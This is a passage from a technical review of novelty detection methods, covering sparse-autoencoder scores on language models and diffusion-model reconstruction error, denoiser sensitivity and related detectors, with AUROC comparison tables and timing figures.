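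One experiment used a small language model trained on simple children's stories without typing errors, and a sparse autoencoder trained on the model's activations. The average score was 527.9 for ordinary stories, 558.0 for modern poetry, 568.7 for stories with a typo in half the words, and 600.4 for Shakespeare. When every word had a typo, the number of different units a text activated rose by nearly 30%.

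The averages were in the expected order, but individual texts were harder to separate. Scores for texts with typos in 20% of their words overlapped considerably with those for clean text. The overlap was greater in Llama 3.1 8B, a much larger model that had probably seen many typos in training.

It is also unclear how much the reconstruction error contributes to the score. Suresh and colleagues report that the error was higher on Shakespeare and poetry. But if *s* is on the same scale as the error it divides, the first term is about 1 for a typical training input, and nearly all of the average score of 527.9 comes from the second term. That term may partly measure complexity, since a text with random typos takes more information to describe than the same text without them.

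Other results suggest that reconstruction error alone would be a weak signal for ordinary text. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) tested sparse autoencoders on encyclopedia articles from outside their training mixture. Replacing a language model's activations with the reconstructions hardly changed its predictions on these articles or on held-out text from the mixture. The articles were only mildly unfamiliar because the mixture was already broad, but a detector also has to find mild shifts.

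Sparse autoencoders also make reconstruction errors on known inputs. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes these errors as persistent and poorly understood, and cites a case in which using reconstructed activations degraded a language model about as much as cutting its training computation to a tenth. When errors on known inputs are this large, they can hide the extra error that unfamiliar inputs cause.

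### Dependence on labels and on the predicted class

The sparse autoencoders in the two image detectors learn without labels, but the class averages require a label for every training image. This requirement adds little work if the developer already has the labels from training the classifier, but it prevents the detectors from being used on data without classes, such as vibration recordings from a healthy motor.

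The detectors also rely on the classifier to choose the right average profile. The ViT in Oh and colleagues' tests classifies 81% of ImageNet test images correctly, so the detector uses the wrong profile for nearly one known image in five. Mistaking an Eskimo dog for a Siberian husky makes little difference, because their profiles have a cosine similarity of 0.94. Mistaking a Shih Tzu for a railway carriage would probably cause a false alarm, because the similarity is only 0.03. Such an alarm can still be useful, since the classifier's answer is wrong, but the benchmark counts it as an error.

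The classifier assigns a novel image to the class whose features it most resembles by the classifier's measure, so the detector compares the image with one of the profiles most likely to fit. This may be one reason that images close to the known classes remain hard to detect.

Learning which units normally occur together is one way to avoid both requirements. Shaheen and Mendelson (2026) do this for language models that should handle requests on only one subject, in *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions*. They record the ten most active units at each layer and use known texts to estimate how often a unit in one layer accompanies each unit in the next. A text with many unlikely pairs is probably outside the subject. A simpler version only checked whether the known texts contained the same combinations. Its average AUROC was 0.916 with pairs of units from adjacent layers and 0.845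 with single units.

The method worked well for broad differences in subject, but its performance fell sharply with a two-billion-parameter model on CLINC150, a collection of user requests with 150 narrowly defined purposes. Shaheen and Mendelson explain that the units are too coarse to distinguish that many purposes, so different requests activate overlapping sets.

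## Reconstruction error in diffusion models

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from pure noise and removing it in many small steps. To train the model, a developer adds random noise of varying strength to each known image, and the network learns to predict the original with the smallest possible squared error.

A network trained this way on known data can also be used to detect unfamiliar inputs. The detector adds noise to an input, uses the network to remove it, and measures how much the result differs from the original input. Yoon and colleagues' denoising autoencoder learned to remove noise of only one strength, whereas a diffusion model can remove noise ranging from barely visible to strong enough to hide the image completely.

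### The noise level as a bottleneck

Noise limits how much information about the input reaches the network, much as a narrow code does in an autoencoder. With very little noise, almost the whole image remains visible, so the model can restore familiar and unfamiliar images alike. With so much noise that nothing of the image remains, the model generates a new image like those it was trained on, so the error is large even for familiar images. At intermediate noise levels, the model has to fill in missing detail from what it learned in training, which should work better for familiar images.

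Developers fix the width of an autoencoder's code before training, so trying another width means training another network. With a diffusion model, they can change the noise level for each input without retraining.

The version that needs the least compute uses one noise level and one run of the network. Wang and colleagues check an agent's proposed actions this way, drawing the noise level at random. They also train a second diffusion model on the situations in the agent's training record and use it to decide whether to reward or penalize an unfamiliar action. The agent gets a bonus if the action is expected to lead to a familiar situation at least as promising as the one after the best familiar action, and a penalty otherwise.

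### Denoising from a hundred levels

Graham, Nachev and colleagues (2022), in *Denoising diffusion models for out-of-distribution detection*, use many noise levels instead of choosing one. They add noise to the input at 100 of their model's 1,000 levels and denoise from each back to a clean image. Moving one level at a time would take 50,500 runs of the network, but a faster sampler that skips levels needs only 5,050.

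The method compares each of the 100 reconstructions with the input by squared error and by LPIPS, a measure based on a classifier's features, which gives 200 numbers per input. It converts each number to standard deviations from its average on held-out known images, then takes the mean of all 200 as the novelty score.

Reconstructions from a model trained on SVHN's house numbers show the effect of the bottleneck. Reconstructed house numbers still resembled their originals after noise up to about level 500 or 600. Reconstructions of photographs, faces and flipped house numbers began to differ from the input at level 100 and had almost nothing in common with it by level 400. Above about level 700, the outputs looked like new house numbers whatever the input. Those high levels add little information, but leaving them out did not improve the average result.

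Graham and colleagues also turned the known images upside down and treated them as novel. This controls for complexity, because an upside-down image has the same pixels as the original. The table gives the AUROC.

| Known data | Autoencoder, squared error | Diffusion, squared error | Diffusion, both measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | 0.590 | 0.836 | **0.886** |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.501 | 0.572 | **0.632** |
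| CelebA | 0.532 | 0.865 | **0.933** |
| SVHN | 0.499 | **0.588** | 0.582 |

The autoencoder is at or near chance. The diffusion model has clearly learned which way up faces and clothes should be, but its results on CIFAR-10 and SVHN are much weaker. When the images were mirrored left to right, the AUROC was close to 0.5 for faces and CIFAR-10 photographs, as expected, because a mirrored face is still an ordinary face.

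The researchers also used six kinds of medical image, such as chest X-rays and breast MRI, and treated each in turn as the known kind. The AUROC was at least 0.993 every time. However, the kinds look very different from one another, and an ordinary autoencoder also scored at least 0.895.

### Filling in missing squares

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Diffusion Inpainting*, remove parts of the image instead of adding noise to all of it. They divide the image into an 8-by-8 grid, delete alternate squares as on a checkerboard, and let the diffusion model fill the gaps, starting from noise. At each denoising step, the method resets the remaining squares to the original image with the amount of noise for that step, so the model has to make the filled squares fit their surroundings.

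The next attempt deletes the other half of the squares, so no distinctive part of the image stays visible in every attempt. The novelty score is the median LPIPS distance between the input and the filled-in versions from ten attempts.

The size of the gaps is another bottleneck. With MNIST digits as the known data and handwritten Japanese characters (the KMNIST dataset) as the novel data, the checkerboard gave an AUROC of 0.984. A single square over the middle of the image did slightly worse than guessing, because it removed too much of the digits as well. For faces, the central square worked slightly better than the checkerboard, probably because the centre of a face can largely be predicted from the rest.

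### How much depends on the error measure

After training on CIFAR-10, both methods are good at recognizing house numbers as unfamiliar, a task at which ordinary autoencoders fail. Much of that success comes from the choice of error measure, as changing the measure shows.

| Method | Known data | Novel data | Squared error | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 noise levels | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.402 | **0.985** |
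| 100 noise levels | CIFAR-10 | CelebA | **0.703** | 0.505 |
| 100 noise levels | CelebA | SVHN | 0.775 | **1.000** |
| 100 noise levels | SVHN | CelebA | **0.997** | 0.875 |
| Missing squares | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.155 | **0.992** |
| Missing squares | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.548 | **0.607** |
| Missing squares | KMNIST | MNIST | 0.835 | **0.978** |

With squared error, both methods still rank house numbers as more familiar than the photographs in CIFAR-10. Using 100 noise levels hardly helps, since a diffusion model with a single level scored 0.378. So a diffusion model does not by itself remove the bias towards simple images that affects autoencoders. LPIPS removes it on this pair, but is no better than guessing on faces. Graham and colleagues use both measures, which avoids the worst result of either and scores 0.979 on house numbers and 0.685 on faces.

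A diffusion model can also reconstruct features instead of pixels. In *Diffusion-based Layer-wise Semantic Reconstruction for Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024), the pixel errors of known and novel images overlapped heavily, but errors on features from a pre-trained network separated them clearly. With CIFAR-10 as the known data and house numbers as the novel data, the AUROC was 0.989 for the diffusion model, 0.840 for a variational autoencoder and 0.577 for an ordinary autoencoder. All three used the same kind of feature score.

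### Why novel data can have the lower error

*DUO* (Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic, 2026) gives a mathematical account of these reversals for an ideal denoiser, one that makes the smallest possible average squared error on known data. Given a noisy input *y*, this denoiser returns the average of all the known originals that could have produced *y*, weighted by how likely each one is.

Tweedie's formula expresses this average through the density of noisy known data, p_σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise:

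D(y) = y + σ² · ∇log p_σ(y)

The gradient ∇log p_σ(y), called the score, points toward values that are more common among noisy known data, so denoising moves the input that way. Suppose the known data are single numbers from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and the noise also has variance 1. The noisy numbers then have variance 2, the score is −y/2, and the ideal denoiser returns y/2.

The result splits the difference in mean error between novel and known data into two terms:

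error gap = (difficulty of novel data − difficulty of known data) + mismatch

The difficulty of a dataset is the mean error of a denoiser that is ideal for that same dataset. It is not zero, because noise destroys information that no denoiser can recover. The difference in difficulty can be positive or negative. The mismatch is the mean squared difference between the outputs of the known-data denoiser and those of a denoiser ideal for novel data, when both receive noisy novel inputs. If q_σ is the density of noisy novel data, Tweedie's formula turns the mismatch into

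σ⁴ · average of |∇log p_σ(y) − ∇log q_σ(y)|²

which cannot be negative.

To prove this, Javid and colleagues write the known-data denoiser's error on a novel input as the novel-data denoiser's error plus the difference between the two outputs. Squaring the sum produces a cross term. The novel-data denoiser returns the average of the possible originals, so for any given noisy input its errors average to zero and the cross term disappears. This leaves the difficulty of the novel data plus the mismatch, and subtracting the difficulty of the known data gives the error gap.

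If the difference in difficulty is −0.05 and the mismatch is 0.02, the error gap is −0.03. The novel data then have the lower mean error even though the denoiser was not trained on them, so a detector that flags large errors would tend to miss them.

The bell-curve example shows how such figures arise. Suppose the novel numbers have the same mean as the known ones but a variance of 0.25. Their ideal denoiser returns y/5 and has a mean error of 0.2, compared with 0.5 for the known numbers and their own denoiser, so the difference in difficulty is −0.3. The outputs of the two denoisers differ by 0.3y, which gives a mismatch of 0.09 · 1.25, or about 0.11. The gap is therefore about −0.19. The novel numbers look familiar because they lie close to the mean. Nalisnick and colleagues explained the high likelihood of house numbers in the same way.

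A trained network only approximates the ideal denoiser, so Javid and colleagues measured the two terms on networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with house numbers as the novel data. Another network, trained on house numbers, served as the denoiser for the novel data. House numbers were much easier to denoise, and the mismatch offset only 18% to 51% of that advantage, depending on the noise level and dataset. The sum of the two estimated terms was within 8.3% of the observed gap. These two dataset pairs had the strongest reversals, so the results explain those cases but don't show how common they are.

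The result also corrects an earlier argument in *EigenScore* (Shoushtari, Wang and colleagues, 2025) that a denoiser trained on known data always has a larger expected error on novel data. That paper's proof compares two denoisers on the same data, so it accounts only for the mismatch. A detector uses one denoiser on two kinds of data, so the difference in difficulty between them also affects the error. Shoushtari is an author of both papers.

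### A novel point between two known ones

Javid and colleagues also analyse known data that lie on two parallel flat sheets, with the novel data on the plane midway between them. In one dimension, the sheets become two points. Suppose every known input is either −1 or 1, equally often, and every novel input is 0. The ideal denoiser then returns

D(y) = tanh(y/σ²)

which runs smoothly from −1 to 1 and is 0 when y is 0.

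Under heavy noise, a noisy input of, say, 2.4 is almost equally likely to have come from either known point. The denoiser therefore outputs roughly their average, about 0, which is correct for novel data and wrong by about 1 for known data. With less noise, it can distinguish which known point is nearer, so it moves known inputs back to their original values and a novel 0 towards −1 or 1. The table gives mean squared errors for three noise levels, along with the denoiser's uncertainty, which is the variance of the known originals that could have produced the noisy input.

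| σ | Known error | Novel error | Known uncertainty | Novel uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.90 | **0.09** | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 0.45 | **0.39** | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.64 | 0.07 | 0.36 |

At the two higher noise levels, the novel point has a lower reconstruction error than the familiar one, so the error ranks them correctly only at the lowest level. The uncertainty is greater for the novel point at every level, and *DUO* proves that this holds for the two sheets in general. The difference in uncertainty almost vanishes under very heavy noise, so the choice of noise level still matters in practice.

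Denoising in many steps does not remove the problem. A many-step process returns one plausible original instead of the average, so here it would return −1 or 1. A novel 0 would always have an error of 1. At σ = 3, the known points would have a higher mean error, about 1.8, because the process would return the wrong point nearly half the time.

Bouman and Heskes's autoencoders had a similar weakness between two clusters, but the ideal denoiser fails even though it uses the exact density of the known data.

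### Measuring sensitivity in the features

The uncertainty can be computed without any novel data, because it equals σ² times the slope of the denoiser. In the example with σ = 0.5, the slope at y = 0 is 4, so changing the noisy input by 0.01 moves the output by 0.04. At y = 1, the same change moves it by less than 0.0001. For images, the slope is a large table of derivatives, one for each pair of input and output pixels.

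Javid and colleagues measure a similar response inside the network. They add noise to the image, then nudge the noisy image forwards and backwards along 32 random directions. For each direction, they record how much the features at one intermediate layer change. Feature sensitivity is the total strength of the three main patterns in these changes, and a high value indicates that the image is unfamiliar.

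Detection uses an intermediate layer because later layers can weaken or cancel the response. With CIFAR photographs as the known data and house numbers as the novel data, the selected layers responded more strongly to the house numbers on average. At the network's output, the difference was close to zero or reversed.

Sensitivity has its own blind spot. In the two-point example, suppose the novel input is 5 instead of 0. With σ = 0.5 the denoiser confidently returns 1, so its sensitivity is almost zero and the input looks familiar. But the squared error is 16. It therefore makes sense to combine the signals:

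S(x) = γ · error + (1 − γ) · sensitivity

Both terms are in standard deviations from their mean on known images, and γ is a weight between 0 and 1.

### Calibration with known images only

Javid and colleagues choose the method's settings using 500 held-out known images. To choose a layer, they rotate these images by 90, 180 and 270 degrees and also flip them vertically. They treat the altered copies as novel and pick the layer whose sensitivity best separates them from the originals. From five noise levels, they then choose the three at which the sensitivity varies least, relative to its average, across the unaltered images.

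The weight γ depends on how strongly each signal responds to the altered copies and on how closely the signals correlate on known images. It was 0.21 for CIFAR-10, 0.32 for CIFAR-100, 0.44 for SVHN and 0.51 for CelebA.

Rotated copies are a reasonable substitute for novel images when the known images have a normal orientation, as faces and house numbers do. They would be less useful for microscope slides, which can be any way up. Even on ordinary photographs, choosing the layer and noise levels with genuine novel images from one other dataset, instead of rotated copies, raised the average AUROC from 0.897 to 0.920. That dataset was also one of the test sets, though the individual images were different.

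### Results on twelve pairs

The main comparison uses four datasets of 32-by-32-pixel images, treating each in turn as known and the other three as novel. The table gives the AUROC for Graham and colleagues' multi-level denoising and for the two signals separately and together. Squared error here comes from a single denoising step at each of several noise levels.

| Known data | Novel data | Multi-level denoising | Squared error | Sensitivity | Error and sensitivity |
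|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.922 | 0.996 | 0.991 | **1.000** |
| CelebA | CIFAR-100 | 0.928 | 0.993 | 0.978 | **1.000** |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.992 | 0.558 | 0.997 | **1.000** |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.618 | 0.601 | 0.861 | **0.876** |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.944 | 0.148 | **0.988** | 0.986 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.642 | 0.827 | 0.800 | **0.872** |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.462 | 0.524 | 0.633 | **0.657** |
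| CIFAR-100 | CelebA | 0.496 | **0.697** | 0.501 | 0.544 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 0.870 | 0.122 | **0.899** | 0.839 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.963 | 0.993 | 0.861 | **0.995** |
| SVHN | CIFAR-100 | 0.972 | 0.994 | 0.866 | **0.994** |
| SVHN | CelebA | 0.996 | **1.000** | 0.900 | 0.996 |
| Average | | 0.817 | 0.704 | 0.856 | **0.897** |

Scores for multi-level denoising range from almost perfect to slightly worse than guessing. It scores 0.992 at detecting house numbers after training on faces, but 0.462 at detecting CIFAR-10 images after training on CIFAR-100. Filling in missing squares averages lower, at 0.771.

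The comparison includes every pair of datasets in both directions, so it also works as a swap test like the one Finke and colleagues ran on jets. Squared error scores 0.993 when the model is trained on house numbers and tested on CIFAR-10 photographs, and 0.148 when the datasets are swapped. These sum to only slightly more than 1, so this detector mostly measures which images are harder to denoise. The combined score reaches 0.995 and 0.986 in the same two directions.

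Most of the weak results occur when the model is trained on CIFAR-100. Its 100 classes cover a wider range of subjects than CIFAR-10's ten, which may be why a model trained on it is worse at detecting CIFAR-10 images as novel than a CIFAR-10 model is at detecting CIFAR-100 images. On faces, the combined score of 0.544 is close to guessing and worse than squared error alone, because γ gives most of the weight to sensitivity, which does not separate known from novel images on this pair. Each test uses 500 known and 500 novel images, so a score near 0.5 has a standard error of roughly 0.02, and small leads on the hard pairs are weak evidence that one method is better.

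The method also works on larger images. With 256-by-256-pixel human faces as the known data, it scored 0.999 on both animal faces and microscope images. With ImageNet pictures reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, it scored 0.813 on textures and 0.952 on house numbers, where multi-level denoising scored 0.208.

In a small test on simulated walking and hopping robots, the combined score detected random movements almost perfectly. It did little better than chance (0.513 to 0.579) when the novel movements came from a moderately skilled controller and the known data included similar movements from that controller's training.

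### Running costs

Javid and colleagues timed several detectors on one data-centre graphics processor, processing a single image at a time.

| Detector | Runs of the network | Seconds per image | Average AUROC, 12 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing squares | 10,000 | 190.85 | 0.771 |
| EigenScore | 7,000 | 9.48 | 0.838 |
| Multi-level denoising | 350 | 3.62 | 0.817 |
| Error and sensitivity | 197 | 0.28 | **0.897** |
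| DiffPath | **10** | 0.29 | 0.784 |
| GEPC | 16 | **0.15** | 0.784 |

Of the 197 runs, 192 are for sensitivity (32 directions, two nudges each, at three noise levels) and five are for the reconstruction error. None depends on the result of another, so the processor can handle many at once. DiffPath takes about as long with only ten runs because it denoises step by step, so each run needs the result of the one before.

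The comparison uses a lighter form of multi-level denoising than the original, with 350 runs instead of 5,050. Graham and colleagues found that cutting the starting levels from 100 to 25 reduced the number of runs to 1,225 and lowered the AUROC by only about 0.006 on average. They consider their method suitable for medical images, where an answer within minutes may be fast enough, but less so for self-driving cars. Even at 0.28 seconds, the combined score would be slow for a car's camera, which records many images per second.

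### Other signals from the denoiser

EigenScore, like several other recent methods, uses more than the size of the error. It measures the uncertainty in the denoiser's output along the few directions in which the possible originals vary most. Shoushtari and colleagues leave out the other directions because under heavy noise these mainly reflect the noise itself. In their tests, EigenScore with fixed settings had an average AUROC of 0.834 on the same twelve pairs, compared with 0.652 for squared error. The 0.834 is close to the 0.838 that Javid and colleagues report. Shoushtari and colleagues obtained their headline figure of 0.869 by tuning the number of noise levels and the averaging method on validation data.

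Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2025), in *SCOPED*, compare the length of the score vector with the curvature of the log density:

T(x) = |score|² / curvature

For known data, the numerator and denominator have the same average, so typical inputs have a ratio close to 1. If the data are *d* independent numbers from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance σ², the ratio is |x|²/(dσ²). The most probable point, all zeros, has a ratio of 0, so it stands out, as in Nalisnick and colleagues' typicality test.

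The ratio is not exactly 1 for real networks, so Barkley and colleagues estimate its distribution on known data and flag values that are unusually high or low. For images, they do this at two noise levels and keep the more unusual result. Each level takes one run of the network and one derivative calculation that needs a similar amount of compute. The method uses little compute but is less accurate, at least in the twelve-pair comparison, where it averaged 0.756.

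DiffPath and its successor DiffPathV2 measure the shape of the path an image takes as a diffusion model gradually turns it into noise. They can use a single model for many kinds of known data. In the twelve-pair comparison, that model was trained on CelebA, even for the tests where CelebA faces were the novel data, so DiffPath's score of 0.887 on faces with CIFAR-100 as the known data is hard to compare with the other results. GEPC checks whether the denoiser treats an image and its transformed copies consistently, for instance whether denoising a rotated image gives the same result as rotating the denoised one. Its AUROC was 0.935 on faces with CIFAR-10 as the known data, the best of any method on that pair, but only 0.427 on CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-100 as the known data.
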